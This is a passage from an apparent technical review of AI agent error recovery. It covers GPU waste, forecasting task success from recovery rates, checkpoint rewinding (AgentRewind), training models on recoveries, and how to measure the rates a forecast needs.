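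Pakhomov and colleagues measured GPU time directly, but did not separate failed runs from other waste. Across eight language models, 52% of GPU time went to work the answer required, 22% went to unnecessary work, and 26% was idle. These figures probably overstate typical waste, because the researchers kept only nine of 28 realistic tasks, chosen partly because agents wasted time on them. The researchers also simulated the GPUs by replaying the results and timing of earlier training runs.

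Telling agents to keep every GPU busy raised the share of unnecessary work from 21% to 26% in runs with two Claude models. The planning harness removed more than 80% of the extra time across five models.

Planning is cheap compared with large training runs. Zhou and colleagues' campaign cost about $12,000, and the agents' use of language models made up 9% of that. With Claude models, a typical run of the planning harness cost $0.17 to $15 in tokens and in most cases freed GPU time worth $8 to $394. With GPT-6 Astra, the tokens cost $18 to $183 per run, so planning with an expensive model could cost more than it saves.

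In smaller experiments, the language model may be the main expense. The study by Au and colleagues took more than a thousand two-hour runs. They estimated that repeating it with a leading model would cost tens of thousands of dollars, or tens of dollars per run.

OpenAI's spending suggests how much AI companies may be willing to pay for agents. In October 2026, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* also values the researchers' use at the prices outside customers pay, which may differ from what it costs OpenAI.

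The $2,400 covers successful work, failed attempts and checking, so it doesn't measure the cost of retries alone. It would rise if agents needed more retries or if researchers gave them more work.

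## From recovery rates to end-to-end success

The repair-pass formula uses a recovery rate to predict how often an agent will finish a whole task. The prediction's accuracy depends on the rates and assumptions behind it. Experiments that deliberately improve recovery can partly test the prediction by measuring whether completion also rises.

### Putting measured rates into the formula

Suppose again that a task has ten necessary steps, the agent gets each right 90% of the time, and its checks raise no false alarms. The table applies three of the recovery rates from earlier sections to this task.

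| Recovery rate | What the researchers counted | Ten-step success | Longest task finished at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | 6 steps |
| 18.7% | Wrong steps by a small model using software tools | 43% | 8 steps |
| 54.8% | Errors in desktop tasks | 63% | 14 steps |
| 86.2% | Streaks of crashed machine learning programs | 87% | 49 steps |

Li and Cai, Duan and colleagues, and Au and colleagues counted errors differently and used different tasks and language models, so readers cannot use these rows to rank the agents.

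The 90% per-step success rate is also an assumption, and it matters as much as the recovery rate. Qwen3-8B, the model with the 18.7% recovery rate, got 19.5% of its steps wrong. With that error rate, the formula gives a 11% chance of completing ten steps without repair and 18% with it, compared with 35% and 43% under the 90% assumption. A forecast should therefore take both rates from the same agent doing the same kind of work.

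Even with matching rates, the formula can mispredict success because it assumes that a task succeeds if no error remains and fails otherwise. But Qwen3-8B passed some tasks with unrepaired errors, and the agents in Duan and colleagues' data failed 40% of the tasks in which they had repaired every known error.

### A mixture of crashes and silent errors

A single average also hides the difference between visible and silent errors. Suppose 80% of an agent's errors are crashes, which it repairs 86.2% of the time. The other 20% are silent, and it repairs 16% of those, the rate at which GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely without help in SecondChance. The average recovery rate is then 0.8 × 86.2% + 0.2 × 16%, or 72%, and the agent finishes 75% of ten-step tasks.

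Silent errors are a fifth of all errors in this example but 60% of the unrepaired ones. The table shows what happens when the agent gets better at repairing one kind or the other.

| Crashes repaired | Silent errors repaired | Ten-step success |
|---|---|---|
| 86.2% | 16% | 75% |
| 96.8%, as AIDE achieved with a shared record of bugs | 16% | 82% |
| 100% | 16% | 84% |
| 86.2% | 50% | 81% |
| 86.2% | 100% | 89% |

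Even with perfect crash recovery, the agent fails about one task in six. The 80–20 split is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If half of the errors were silent, the agent would finish 61% of tasks, and perfect crash recovery would raise that only to 65%.

To count towards the 16% from Dokme and colleagues, the agent also had to finish the task, so the forecast counts the difficulty of the remaining work twice. Replacing that figure with 21%, the share of errors that GPT-6.1-sol corrected, raises the forecast by less than one percentage point.

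### What would change the forecast

The 75% also depends on the assumptions that each error is equally likely to be repaired whatever happened before, that a repaired error has no lasting effect, that checking never damages good work, and that the agent always has the resources for a repair. The next table relaxes one assumption at a time, again with invented values.

| Change to the example | Ten-step success |
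|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| The agent repairs every error in 72% of runs and no errors in the rest | 82% |
| After the first error, even a repaired one, the chance of a new error doubles to 20% per step | 70% |
| The check flags 10% of correct work, and one needless correction in ten does damage | 69% |
| The check flags 10% of correct work, and half of the needless corrections do damage | 47% |
| The budget covers at most two repairs | 73% |
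| The budget covers at most one repair | 63% |

False alarms can do so much damage because they affect the 90% of steps that were right in the first place.

Shared causes can raise or lower the forecast. If the unrepaired errors all occur in the same few runs, more of the other runs succeed, as the second row shows. But a shared cause can also make extra repair attempts useless. With a 54.8% chance of repairing each error, a second, independent attempt would raise ten-step success from 63% to 81%. If whatever made the first attempt fail also makes the second fail, success stays at 63%.

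### Returning to an earlier state

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents finish more tasks when they can go back to an earlier point in a run. The system saves the agent's record and workspace files at each decision. A stuck agent can choose one of these checkpoints and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the record and files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

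The main test used 82 software engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. Each time the agent submitted its work, a program reported back the first unmet requirement. A run failed if the first unmet requirement was the same for five submissions in a row. The table compares four strategies.

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
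| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen checkpoint, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |
| Continue, while a monitor blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |

Starting again with notes but no checkpoints raised GPT-5.4's success by 16 percentage points, and adding checkpoints raised it by another 10. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference between restarting and rewinding could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of about four tasks, while restarting lowered it to 70.8%.

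The monitor, a small language model that reviewed each action before GPT-5.4 took it, cut GPT-5.4's success almost in half. The formula predicts a loss like this when a check often rejects good work, but Zhuang and colleagues did not count the false alarms.

One assignment shows why rewinding can work better than continuing or restarting. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately broken for testing. A wrong setting made the cataloguing program overwrite those six files. The agent that continued could not recreate them exactly. The agent that restarted got the files back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The agent that rewound returned to the point before it ran the cataloguing program, kept its repairs, and chose the right setting.

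An overall success rate can't show whether agents recovered better or made fewer errors after going back. Zhuang and colleagues therefore took 50 runs that had failed under the first strategy and made two identical copies of each, one for an agent that could only continue and one for an agent that could rewind. The agents that could only continue completed 8% of the runs, and those that could rewind completed 30%. Both started with the same errors, so fewer initial errors can't explain the gain. Extra computing might explain part of it, because the study set no limit on steps, tokens or time.

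Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 failed 37.8% of the assignments. Applying the 30% recovery rate to those failures gives a rough forecast of 74% success, up from 62% but well short of the 88% it achieved with rewinding. In the full runs, agents could rewind before they had failed five times at the same requirement, so they probably had less damage to undo. A recovery rate measured late in a run may therefore underestimate what earlier recovery can achieve.

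Restoring only part of the state was much less useful. When the system restored the agent's record but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% for agents that never rewound. The record no longer matched the files, the same mismatch that lowered accuracy in the earlier grid-filling experiment. Restoring the files but not the record gave 65.9% success, and restoring both without the note gave 51.2%.

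The study provides little evidence about silent errors because a program identified what was wrong for the agents. Its tasks also include many operations that are hard to undo, which favours rewinding.

### Training agents to recover

Training might improve recovery without any extra software around the agent. Hu and colleagues built 8,577 training examples from agents' real failures on office computer tasks. They restored the computer to a point after each mistake and had the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B try to finish the task with hints about the error. If it kept failing, a stronger model tried instead. They kept the first attempt that passed a final check, removed the hints, and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to produce such recoveries without them.

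More practice of any kind might have helped, so the researchers trained another copy of the model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The last two columns of the results table show how often the models completed ordinary tasks from a clean start. The researchers built their training set from MyPCBench tasks, while Odysseys uses live websites that were not in the training set.

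| Training | Noticed an inherited error | Fully recovered (pass@3) | MyPCBench (pass@3) | Odysseys (pass@3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries raised completion on MyPCBench by 15 percentage points, while training on successful runs raised it by 5, so extra practice explains only about a third of the gain. Completion also rose by 11 points on Odysseys, so the model had learned more than the details of its training tasks.

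Better recovery from serious errors probably doesn't explain most of this improvement, because the trained model still fully recovered from fewer than 2% of the errors it inherited. The model may have made fewer errors, or repaired small ones before they spread. Hu and colleagues did not count first errors in the clean-start runs, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Li and Cai's study of ReflectPO counted errors. ReflectPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training makes the more successful actions more likely. The method finds points where attempts with the same beginning led to different results, or where the agent got stuck in a loop. It restores the simulated environment to that point, adds a hint from a stronger model, and has the agent try again. Training then removes the hint and rewards the new actions according to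 how much they improved the result.

ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score on BFCL and τ²-bench from 39.6% to 45.4%, while Reinforce++, a standard training method, raised it to 41.3%. The agent trained with ReflectPO made fewer errors than the one trained with Reinforce++, and the share of wrong steps it repaired was only 2.5 percentage points higher.

The small rise in recovery probably contributed little. By the formula, repairing 21.2% of wrong steps instead of 18.7% raises ten-step success by about 1 percentage point at Qwen3-8B's original error rate. The score was 4 points higher than with Reinforce++, so fewer errors probably account for most of the difference.

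Li and Cai also tested the method without its recovery practice, keeping only its new way of deciding which actions deserved credit. This version scored 43.2%, so the practice accounted for about 2 of the 4 points. Better recovery may explain only part of those 2 points, because practising repairs could also teach a model which errors to avoid.

### Measuring rescues and harms

The effect of a recovery step is clearest when researchers continue the same run with and without it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using the language model Qwen3-14B on simulated household tasks described in text. Partway through a task, they replaced the agent's current observation with one from two actions earlier. They then made two copies of the run. In one, the agent carried on, and in the other, the harness had it look around again, which is called a refresh.

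Both copies began in the same state, and the model always chose its most likely output, so any difference in the result came from the refresh. A rescue is a task that succeeds only with the refresh, and a harm is one that succeeds only without it. The table shows the results for 106 tasks.

| Observation before the refresh | Rescues | Harms | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
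| Outdated | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

With so few tasks, either change in success could be due to chance. Refreshing after an outdated observation changed 27 results for a net gain of seven tasks, so the average change leaves out many rescues and harms that offset each other. Rescues and harms correspond to the two sides of the break-even condition in the repair-pass formula, measured on whole tasks instead of single steps.

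New information was apparently not the main reason refreshing helped. In a separate test, a refresh four actions after the outdated observation rescued ten tasks. Eight of these also succeeded when the agent looked around but the harness hid what it saw. The extra action may have moved the agent off a failing path, as a fresh attempt might.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to decide when to refresh. It estimates whether the agent has seen something wrong and how likely the task is to succeed with and without a refresh. Harms get twice the weight of rescues. If the agent has a 50% chance of success without a refresh and 60% with one, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1. Because the score is negative, the system does not refresh.

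On 300 new runs, this policy raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. It never refreshed after a correct observation. A detector that looked only for signs of a wrong observation, and refreshed about as often, reached 72.3%, so it remains uncertain how much predicting the outcome helps. Observations that were two actions old cut success from 81% to 60%, and the policy brought it back to 69%, recovering less than half of the loss.

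Another way to limit harm is to step in only when an agent is unlikely to repair an error unaided. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict this from the goal and at most the last five steps. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents did not repair, depending on the agent. They did not test whether stepping in on those errors would have helped.

### What a useful forecast requires

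Forecasting a particular agent's success requires separate measurements for each stage of the task, because an agent may easily repair its code but never detect a bad data split.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| First-error rate | Run the stage many times from a clean start and record how often an error occurs |
| Catch rate | Restart the agent just after real errors, including silent ones, without a warning |
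| Repair rate | Count how many of the caught errors are gone when the run ends |
| False-alarm and breakage rates | Have the agent check correct work, then count what it flags and what it damages |
| Reversibility | Look for a working repair to each error before testing the agent |
| Cost per attempt | Record the time, compute and money spent on every attempt, including failures |

Ordinary runs usually contain too few silent errors to estimate how often the agent repairs them. In the mixture of crashes and silent errors, 500 steps would produce about 50 errors, only ten of them silent. If the agent repaired two of those ten, its true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Restarting the agent from saved errors gives a much better estimate, but the evaluator still needs ordinary runs to learn how common each kind of error is.

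The kind of error also matters within a stage. On BFCL errors with a known fix, the models in SecondChance used a repair plan to correct 57 of 156 unwanted changes elsewhere in the data, but only 2 of 24 wrong values. Nine of the errors that Dokme and colleagues tracked through 30 BFCL runs were immediately irreversible. Another 14 were still repairable when the run ended, and better recovery can help only with errors like these.

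The number of calls needed for a recovery should include those made in failed attempts. When Dokme and colleagues gave models a repair plan for errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls for each complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415, mostly because so many of its attempts failed. An agent limited to a small number of calls may not reach a recovery rate measured without a limit.

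Peng and colleagues recommend choosing the stages and the forecasting method before running any complete tasks. The evaluator can multiply the stage success rates if the agent follows one fixed path and the rates already include repairs within each stage. If the agent can return to earlier stages, or if one stage changes the odds at the next, the evaluator needs a simulation that follows the agent from state to state. The forecast should also come with a range. By their approximation, if each of ten stages is measured 50 times, a forecast of 75% would have a range of about 65% to 87%. The range would be wider if the measurements share tasks.

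The evaluator then has to run the agent on complete tasks that were not used to estimate the rates, because good results on separate stages do not guarantee good results on the whole. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, a software benchmark on which agents score about 80% or more when they start each milestone from correct code, but at most 38% when they work through the same projects continuously. If complete runs fall below the forecast range, the evaluator can change one condition at a time to find out which assumption failed.
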